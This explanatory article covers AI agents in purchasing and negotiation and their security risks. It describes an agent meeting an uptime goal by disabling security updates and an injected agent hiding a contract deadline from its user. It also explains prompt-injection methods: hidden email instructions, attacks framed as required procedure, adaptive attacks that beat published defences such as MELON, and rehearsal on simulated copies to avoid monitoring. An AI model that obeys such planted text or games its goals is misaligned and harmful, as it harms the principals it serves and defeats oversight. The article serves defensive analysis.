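# AI agents in contract negotiation, supply chains, critical infrastructure and customer service, and their security risks

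## What AI agents are and what makes them exposed

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal. Companies use agents to agree prices with suppliers, reorder stock and deal with customers, and operators of critical infrastructure have started to use them too. A chatbot's output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it, but an agent's output can go straight to a program that sends an email or places an order. If the agent makes a mistake or is tricked, the company can end up with a bad contract before anyone has checked the output.

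Suppose a furniture maker buys hinges at $4.00 each, and the supplier emails that the price will rise to $4.60 next month. The furniture maker's AI purchasing agent reads the email, looks up the contract, finds that the supplier must give sixty days' notice of any increase, and replies with a counteroffer of $4.20, starting in two months. The furniture maker is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. The supplier is the *counterparty*, the person, company or agent on the other side of the deal. The agent's instructions also contain a *limit* (economists call it a reservation value), which is the worst price or other terms the principal would accept, in this case $4.40. If the supplier learned that limit, it would have little reason to ask for less.

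*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides an agent into five parts: a model, tools, outside data, memory and planning. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict what comes next. The tools are programs the model can call. The hinge agent has tools for reading the inbox, searching contracts and sending mail. The email and the contract are outside data. Memory might hold a note that this supplier settled last year for half the increase it asked for.

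Planning ties these together and usually runs as a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a common version called ReAct, in which the model writes a plan, takes an action, observes the result and repeats. On the first pass, the hinge agent calls the inbox tool, which adds the supplier's words to the text the model is working from. On the next it searches for the contract, and on a later one it sends the reply. Nobody fixed that order in advance. Reid and colleagues reserve "agent" for systems like this and call a predefined chain of model calls a workflow. Agents are more flexible than workflows but less predictable. If the contract search finds nothing, a workflow can only follow a branch its designer thought of, whereas an agent might write to the legal department or guess.

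Each tool gives the agent *privileges*, which are permissions to read data or take an action in a system. Each part of the agent also adds to its *attack surface*, all the points where an outsider can influence a system or get into it. For the hinge agent, those points include the inbox, where anyone with the address can send text to the model. They also include the contract files, if someone outside the purchasing team can edit them, and any tool that another company wrote and can update.

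### Which human check disappears

*Autonomy* is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or review its work. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents that trade and pay, distinguishes four levels of autonomy for financial operations. These levels carry over easily to purchasing, which also ends in a payment.

| Level | What the agent may do | What happens with the hinges | Human check that disappears |
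|---|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Analyse and recommend; people take every action | The agent drafts the $4.20 counteroffer and a buyer sends it | None |
| 1, supervised | Carry out pre-approved types of transaction within strict ceilings; people approve exceptions | The agent sends the counteroffer itself, because the company has pre-approved increases of up to 5% | A buyer reading each routine message before it goes out |
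| 2, delegated | Carry out a broad range of transactions within policy; people review periodically | The agent settles anywhere up to $4.40 or changes supplier, and a manager looks over the month's deals | A buyer approving unusual deals before they take effect |
| 3, fully autonomous | Manage the whole operation; people set only goals and constraints | The agent runs all hardware purchasing against an annual budget | A manager going through the deals at all |

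The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most because a person can stop a strange deal at Level 1 but can only discover it afterward at Level 2. Mao and colleagues draw their line in the same place, and focus on Levels 2 and 3 because they see risks there that supervised settings do not have.

The levels describe permissions, so the same model can be at several levels at once, such as Level 2 for hinges and Level 0 for a ten-year warehouse lease. A company can therefore move an agent up a level by changing a setting, without changing the model and possibly without new testing.

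### Longer tasks, wider use

Companies have more reason to grant autonomy when a model can carry a long job through to the end, and on that score models have improved very fast. The usual yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, times them, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

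p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that take people far longer. It reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and that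 the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing fast and have become harder to measure.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doublings may also differ in how much ability they represent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found tasks taking humans 30 minutes to be barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both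 are tenfold increases.

None of this measures negotiating, running a supply chain, operating a grid or serving customers. METR's tasks are largely software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear success criteria that a program can score. METR is explicit that the 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, and that agents do worse on messier work, so it doesn't mean an agent can be left alone for 16 hours. The hinge negotiation is messy in this sense because the counterparty wants the opposite outcome and no program can score the result. The November update also included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

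A 50% success rate is too low for a company's purchasing agent. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, but the curve can illustrate how much shorter it might be. If b is 1, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic and not METR's estimate, a 16-hour horizon at 50% becomes 4 hours at 80% and about 10 minutes at 99%.

Companies are handing over authority anyway. In a survey of 1,667 senior executives in 33 geographies, which IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics ran from April to June 2026, 48% said that AI agents act across workflows in their organisations (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*). IBM sells AI systems and the respondents were responsible for AI at their companies, so the figure is probably too high for business as a whole. "Act" could also mean anything from Level 1 upwards. *The state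 of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, against 22% at smaller companies.

Figures on how many companies have removed the human check are less reliable. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. By contrast, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. This 19-point drop in one month may be due as much to differences in who answered as to companies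 changing their minds.

### Three ways harm starts

An agent can err with nobody provoking it. An outsider can deceive it. Or an outsider can take over its credentials or its tools.

Reid and colleagues give an invented but plausible example of unprovoked error. A manufacturer's forecasting agent accurately predicts seasonal trends and detects subtle patterns in demand, but then misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A procurement agent relies on the forecast and places rush orders at premium prices for materials to make 105,000 units. They call this a "spiky" capability profile, meaning that a language model can do the hard part of a job well and fail at a part people find easy. This undermines the usual way managers come to trust new employees, which is to watch them handle difficult work and then stop checking the easy work. Repeated testing also helps less than one might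 hope, because a model can respond differently to identical inputs.

An agent can also make errors without being attacked or misreading anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible. It meets that goal as written by switching off security updates, because they require restarts. Similarly, an agent told to buy hinges at the lowest unit price could buy ten years' supply.

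An attacker can deceive an agent just by getting text in front of the model, without a password or a break-in. The supplier's email might falsely claim that steel prices have doubled, which could fool a human buyer too. Or it might contain a line telling the agent to accept $4.60 and close the thread. If the agent complies, that is *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text as data but obeys it as an instruction.

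Takeover is closer to conventional hacking. Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys or tokens, and the agencies warn that attackers can steal these when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly. Whoever holds the key can act as the agent, even when the model isn't running. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, gains all of that access, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The attacker also sends the agent carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own permissions. This makes the agent a *confused deputy*, a trusted program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Real attackers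 could also combine takeover and deception.

Identifying where a loss began is still useful because the remedies differ. A better model should misread fewer charts, but it would not stop someone from using a stolen key. A company would have to test whether the model is also harder to fool.

### What sets the size of the damage

The same error can cost a few dollars or a company's annual profit. Four things make most of the difference: what the agent can reach, how fast it acts, how soon someone notices and whether anyone can undo the action. For losses of money, a rough formula puts them together:

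loss ≈ (1 − u) × min(R, n × v × T)

Here n is the number of bad actions per hour, v is the loss from each, T is the number of hours until someone notices, R is the most the agent's permissions allow it to lose, and u is the share of the loss the company can reverse.

Suppose a large retailer's purchasing agent confuses the price per box with the price per item and overpays by $400 on each of 30 orders an hour. (The numbers are made up.) If someone notices after an hour, the company loses $12,000. If the fault starts on a Friday evening and runs for 60 hours, the company loses $720,000. If the agent can draw on only $250,000, the loss stops at that amount. If suppliers will then cancel three-fifths of the orders by value, the loss falls to $100,000.

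Reach is the factor a company controls most directly. The agencies hold that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, so they insist on *least privilege*, the rule that each user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Speed is harder to give up because it is a large part of why companies use agents. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents can outpace the people monitoring them.

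The time until someone notices a problem, T, depends on the agent's autonomy level and on the cause. At Level 2, a manager who reviews deals monthly may have unintentionally set T at a month. An error no attacker caused tends to leave something visibly odd, such as a warehouse full of hinges, but an attacker with the agent's credentials leaves log entries under a trusted name that look like ordinary work.

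The formula does not cover actions that do all their harm the first time. If the hinge agent reveals its $4.40 limit to the supplier, the harm is done no matter how slowly the agent acts or how soon someone notices. Many payments cannot be reversed either, and Mao and colleagues count irreversible transactions among the features that distinguish financial agents from other uses of language models. Some commands also cannot be undone when they go to *operational technology*, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as a power grid or water plant. Closing a valve again does not bring back the water that has already gone through it. Only a check before such an action can prevent the loss.

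## How hostile text takes control of an agent

Prompt injection is possible because a language model gets its instructions and its outside data as one stream of text. Suppose the supplier uses white type on a white background for the line telling the hinge agent to accept $4.60. A human buyer would not see it, but the agent's inbox tool would pick it up with the rest of the email.

By the time the email arrives, the program that runs the agent has assembled a long text. It contains the company's instructions (including the $4.40 limit), a description of each tool and a record of the agent's work so far. The program adds the email to the end, then splits the whole text into *tokens*, the word fragments that language models work with. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given all the tokens so far. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs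 the model again. It repeats this until the new tokens form a message or a request to use a tool. If they form a request to accept $4.60, the program sends the acceptance. It can't determine whether the request came from the company's instructions or from the hidden line.

Developers try to mark which part of the text has authority by putting labels around outside data and training models to favour the company's instructions over anything in a document. But the labels are more tokens, and the training only makes the agent less likely to obey the email. The agent also can't ignore the email, because a price rise should change what it does next. The company wants the email to affect the counteroffer without affecting whose orders the agent follows, and nothing inside the model guarantees that.

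An injected command can be disguised as routine procedure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes successful attacks that present the harmful step as something the agent must finish before it can do what the user asked. In the hinge negotiation, that could be a notice that the supplier's system only accepts counteroffers with the buyer's maximum price attached.

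### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person talking to the agent tries to override the instructions of the company that runs it. For example, a customer might tell a shop's refund agent that the refund limit no longer applies. In indirect injection, the attacker plants hostile text in something the agent will read through a tool, such as a web page, a document, a support ticket or the output of another program. The attacker may never talk to the agent, and the victim is often the person using it.

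Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed how this works with assistants that run on Gemini, Google's family of models. The attacker sends the victim an email or calendar invitation containing hostile text, which the assistant reads only when the victim asks about their messages or events. In the demonstrations, the text could then make the assistant switch on an appliance in the victim's home, record the victim over Zoom or reveal their location through the web browser. Google deployed mitigations after the researchers reported the problem, and the researchers now rate the remaining risk as very low to medium.

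Indirect attacks have generally worked more often than direct ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public competition in which attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 7.8% of the time when direct and 29.8% when indirect. For prohibited content, the rates were 4.8% and 15.9%. The relative gap was much wider when OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model in 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded. This puts purchasing agents and most other business agents at greater risk, because they spend their time reading what outsiders send them.

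### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

A similar problem, called SQL injection, has been around for nearly thirty years. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever the customer types into an SQL command. A customer who types a piece of SQL instead of an order number can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

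A parameterised query prevents this attack. The programmer writes the command in advance with a blank for the order number, and the database interprets the command separately from whatever fills the blank. If a customer enters SQL instead of an order number, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and doesn't run the text as a command.

Language models do not separate instructions from data. This is David C's central point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, but a language model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, labelling the data and training the model to prefer its instructions are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain. David C concludes that prompt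 injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer or less harmful. So a company should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools. If the company couldn't accept that outcome, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job. David C is also wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

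This argument concerns only whether current models can guarantee resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI seems to accept the basic point. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* recounts that the company acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But a model without a guarantee could still fall for only one attack in a million, which would be good enough for many businesses. How much the lack of a guarantee matters therefore depends on how often attacks succeed.

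### What happens when thousands of people try

The best evidence comes from *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In a 2025 competition, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 leading models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, they got models to break the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested with a single query, and on close to 100% for most models with ten. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition.

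Every attack was indirect in a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes, which makes it closer to the hinge agent's situation. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent, and a planted marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

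Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 0.5%, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Across all 13 models, scores on a science test correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and the correlation could have been due to chance. How a developer trained its models seemed to matter more. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

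These percentages are hard to apply to a real company. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action to aim for, which would give them an advantage over most criminals. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several messages, as a supplier could. The totals also include beginners' attempts and rough drafts, so a skilled attacker would probably beat the average. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

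### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Companies can add defences around a model, and Nasr and colleagues tested 12 that researchers had published. The original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded against most of these defences, but they had typically tested them with a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack that wasn't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program generated a text, checked how the system responded, revised the text and tried again. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

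One defence repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. Known attacks beat this defence as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to it succeed more than 95% of the time. Against a model specially trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% for known attacks to 96% for adapted ones. Of four separate detection programs, the most resistant still let through 71% of adapted attacks, partly because many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notices, and a detector can't block those without also blocking many genuine notices.

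A cleverer defence, called MELON, shows how an attacker benefits from adapting to a defence it knows. MELON runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the outside text must be responsible, and MELON raises the alarm. The automated attacker got past MELON 76% of the time without being told how it worked. When given full knowledge of MELON, the attacker soon learned to add a condition telling the model to disregard the preceding instructions if the task was to summarise. This raised its success rate to 95%.

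Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let those attacking detectors see the detector's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how hard this would be for a criminal. They still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they stop low-effort attacks. But a vendor's claim to block 99% of known attacks is weak evidence that its product will stop an attacker who has studied it.

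Attackers have improved too. In October 2025 people were still better than machines at finding attacks that worked. On a subset of the tests Nasr and colleagues ran, more than 500 human participants collectively beat every defence, while the automated search had a 69% success rate. By July 2026 a machine had done better than people, at least in one comparison. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained against a group of defending models, so that each side's progress forced the other to improve. On a copy of the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants.

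### How far success rates have fallen

Developers train new models on attacks like these, with substantial results. GPT-Red's predecessor discovered an attack that plants fake reasoning steps for the model to continue. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most other figures come from *system cards*, developers' published reports on how new models did in testing, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table also includes figures for Gemini from Google's own research, as SecurityWeek reported them, and from Dziemian and colleagues, who reran 2,679 successful competition attacks.

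| Test | Older model | Newer model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack in an email scenario | Gemini 2.0: 99.8% | Gemini 2.5: 53.6% | SecurityWeek |
| Rerun of successful competition attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gray Swan test, success within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gray Swan test, success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | OpenAI |
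| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, average per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | OpenAI |

The rows are not comparable with each other, but within each row the newer model does much better. Anthropic's later models have roughly kept these gains. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included. But it also reports that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

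The size of the improvement depends heavily on who is attacking. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own automated attacks but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. Counting any success within 15 attempts slightly narrows the difference between two models, but far too little to explain that gap. A likelier reason is that OpenAI trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker it used in its test, so Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against unfamiliar attackers.

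Even the outside tests may make new models look more secure than they are. Gray Swan's benchmark for Astra was a set of 1,810 attacks from competitions earlier in 2026, and Nasr and colleagues warn against testing with a fixed set of old attacks. The comparison between the two Gemini models has the same weakness, because some of the attacks were included for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none had been written for Gemini 3 Pro.

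Claude Opus 5 also had a perfect score in one setting, with no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. That is a great result, but 129 scenarios are not many. If they were a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no failures about one time in twenty.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

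An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, it is still about 34%. Attackers can make many attempts against an agent that reads hundreds of outside emails a day.

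But real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts with very strong attacks.

| Attempts | If tries were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is fairly accurate at 10 attempts but not at 100. One simple explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose the attacker had a 7.5% chance on each attempt in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Three numbers can't prove that this is what happened, but it's plausible that extra attempts help mainly in scenarios where the agent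 is weak.

Safeguards outside the model also make attacks less likely to succeed, but the chance of success still rises with repeated attempts. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded.

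But attackers can learn from failed attempts and reuse text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks also carry over between models. The 44 attacks in their set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with tiny changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

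Because of shared weaknesses like this, a company can't reliably predict its losses from the average rate of successful attacks. If a thousand agents run on the same model, they may go months without a successful attack and then all fail in the same week, after somebody finds a text that works and shares it.

### What monitoring changes

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on whether anyone is watching. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can give them away early. Suppose the company notices each failed try with probability q, and blocks the attacker for good as soon as it does. An attacker who keeps going until one side wins then succeeds with probability

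P = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each try has a 1% chance of success (p) and the company notices 10% of failures (q), the attacker's overall chance of success (P) is about 9%, even with unlimited tries. Without detection, it would be 87% over 200 tries. If the company notices only 1% of failures, the attacker succeeds about half the time.

This assumes that failures leave a trace and that blocking works, and neither is certain. An agent that reads a planted instruction and ignores it makes no failed tool call, so the only evidence is in the text it read. A blocked attacker can come back with a new email address. A patient attacker can also rehearse on a copy of the system, as OpenAI's GPT-Red did with an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, where it could watch the agent's tool calls, before attacking the real one. It got the agent to cut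 the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Anyone monitoring the real machine would have seen few of the failures, because most of them happened in the simulation.

Monitoring for successful attacks is even harder. Dziemian and colleagues generally counted a competition attack only if it left the user with a normal-looking answer, and they doubt that many people would read a long log of tool calls to check.

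### The combination that makes injection costly

A hijacked agent can do little damage if it has access to nothing valuable and can't act. For an attacker to steal information through an agent, the agent must have access to private data, read text from people the company doesn't trust, and be able to send data out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted text and receives the private data through the outgoing channel.

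An attacker can use hostile text to steal data if the agent reads text that outsiders can write, has access to private records, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. If an agent reads only the company's own files, outsiders can't plant hostile text unless they can edit those files. An agent that reads the public web but no private records has no private data to leak. An agent that reads both but can only show its answer to an employee can still mislead the employee, but it can't send the data to the attacker. Restricting an agent this way takes some care, because many tools that look harmless can send data. A calendar invitation can carry a contract price to an outside guest, and a request for a web page can include one in the address.

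Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which injected text has to extract sensitive information from conversations the attacker has never seen. This is harder than getting a model to misbehave in general, because the same text has to work whatever the private conversation contains.

An agent that leaks nothing can still cause losses if it reads untrusted text and can change prices, place orders or move money. The vending machine's agent did not need to reveal a secret to sell expensive goods for $0.50. An agent can even cause a loss by leaving something out, as with the hidden contract deadline.

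The hinge agent has the access and abilities an attacker would want. It has access to the $4.40 limit, can search the company's contracts, reads email from anyone who has the address, and can reply and agree to a price. The furniture maker could block its access to most of the contracts and let it write only to approved suppliers. But to negotiate, the agent still has to read the supplier's messages, have access to roughly what the company will pay, and send replies, and the supplier is the party that would profit from an injection.

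## Agents that negotiate contracts

Large companies were using software to negotiate with suppliers before ChatGPT existed. Pactum, a California company with Estonian founders, is a leading seller of this software, and its customers include Walmart and the industrial manufacturer Honeywell. Its agents mostly handle deals too small for a human buyer to spend a day on, such as a purchase of hinges.

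### How a deployed negotiation runs

Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, describes how Pactum's staff first ask the buyer what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade for which, and what limits it will not go beyond. For the hinges, the buyer might set a target of $4.20 and a limit of $4.40, and permit early payment in return for a lower price.

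The agent then opens a chat with the supplier and asks it to choose between alternatives. Suppose the supplier is short of cash and would take five cents off each hinge for payment in 15 days, while paying that early costs the furniture maker only two cents per hinge in lost interest. Both sides gain from this trade, which they might never have discovered by arguing about price. Jacob Gorm Larsen, then head of digital procurement at the shipping company Maersk, told Kahn that a simple best-price auction reveals little about preferences like these.

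The two sides exchange offers until they agree or one gives up. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, the customer sets the rules and thresholds before launch, anything outside the limits goes to the customer's staff, and the system records every offer and counteroffer. If the supplier accepts terms within the limits, the deal can close without one of the customer's buyers reviewing it.

Whether an agent can close a deal without human approval depends on the customer. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's transport and logistics centre, reports that Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. At Maersk, a person approves the final agreement. Walmart's arrangement is therefore Level 2 autonomy, and Maersk's is closer to Level 1.

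In 2021, Pactum charged customers $120,000 a year for a licence, plus either a share of the first year's gains or $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. Customers who chose the per-negotiation fee paid it whenever Pactum closed a deal, whether or not the deal was good.

### What the Walmart and Honeywell figures show

About 20% of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring enough buyers to negotiate would have cost more than it saved. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt, Lacity and others, Harvard Business Review, November 8, 2022) reports this and is the source of the often-cited figure that Walmart's chatbot closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached. The average saving was 3%.

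The 68% covers the period after Walmart extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. An earlier three-month pilot with 89 suppliers aimed for 20% and reached 64%, according to the blog of Packative, a vendor, which repeats the article's numbers.

The article came out three weeks before ChatGPT. Walmart's chatbot worked from scripts, so the 68% figure is evidence about scripted bargaining and shows very little about language models. Without the chatbot, Walmart would not have negotiated with many of these suppliers at all, so even a fairly poor negotiator could have produced savings. The results don't show that the chatbot did as well as a human buyer would have.

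Walmart was still using Pactum to negotiate payment terms and price discounts in July 2026, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). The recent figures all come from Pactum itself. Its *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* reports that Honeywell has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. It also reports that costs typically fall by 1% to 7% and that customers run $55 billion of spending through the software. The figures have no comparison group, so customers might have achieved some of the savings simply by asking suppliers for a discount.

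Pactum also reports that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. That could well be true of small suppliers who had never got a human's attention before, but they also had good reason to be polite about software their customer was using. Several suppliers in the earlier pilot would have liked to negotiate face to face. A case study from Thunderbird, a business school at Arizona State University, lists supplier relationships among the difficulties at both Walmart and Maersk. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, suppliers trying to win a new customer also often suspect that the buyer only wants their bid to push down the current supplier's price.

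### Bargaining surplus and the price of a disclosed limit

A company can judge its agent only if it knows how good the deal could have been. Suppose the hinge supplier has a limit too, and would lose money on any price below $4.10. The furniture maker won't pay more than $4.40. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the 30 cents separating the two limits is the *bargaining surplus*. The buyer's share of it is

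share = (B − p) / (B − S)

where B is the buyer's limit, S is the seller's limit and p is the price. At $4.20, the furniture maker keeps 20 of the 30 cents, a share of 0.67. On 100,000 hinges a year, that is $20,000 out of $30,000.

Both sides make concessions because neither normally knows the other's limit. The supplier would like to hold out for $4.40, but it would lose the order if the furniture maker's limit were $4.25, so it lowers its price a little. If the furniture maker's agent writes that it can't go above $4.40, the supplier can offer $4.39 and wait. The agent can threaten to walk away, but the supplier knows that $4.39 is still better for the furniture maker than no deal. The furniture maker's share drops from 0.67 to 0.03, or $1,000 a year. The agent has stayed within its limit, so a manager who checks the contract against policy will find nothing wrong.

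An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. If it offers $4.20, then $4.30, then $4.35, then $4.375, the supplier can infer from the shrinking increases that the limit is probably about $4.40. But disclosing the limit is sometimes better. If a rival supplier has offered the same hinges for $4.15, the furniture maker's real limit is about $4.15, and its agent should probably say so.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents' bargaining in supply chains with what game theory predicts. It distinguishes between creating value, handing it to the counterparty, and destroying it through delay or by accepting a deal worse than none. Automation multiplies all three effects. An agent that habitually overpays by ten cents does so on every contract in the programme, whereas a human buyer's mistake affects only one.

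### What a stronger model is worth

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents' negotiation with real goods. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then posted listings and haggled for a week in December 2025, and nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already had, and the employees handed over the goods afterwards.

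Anthropic ran three more copies of the market to compare models. In two of the four runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. From items that sold at least twice across the runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost buyers and sellers 12% to 13% of the price.

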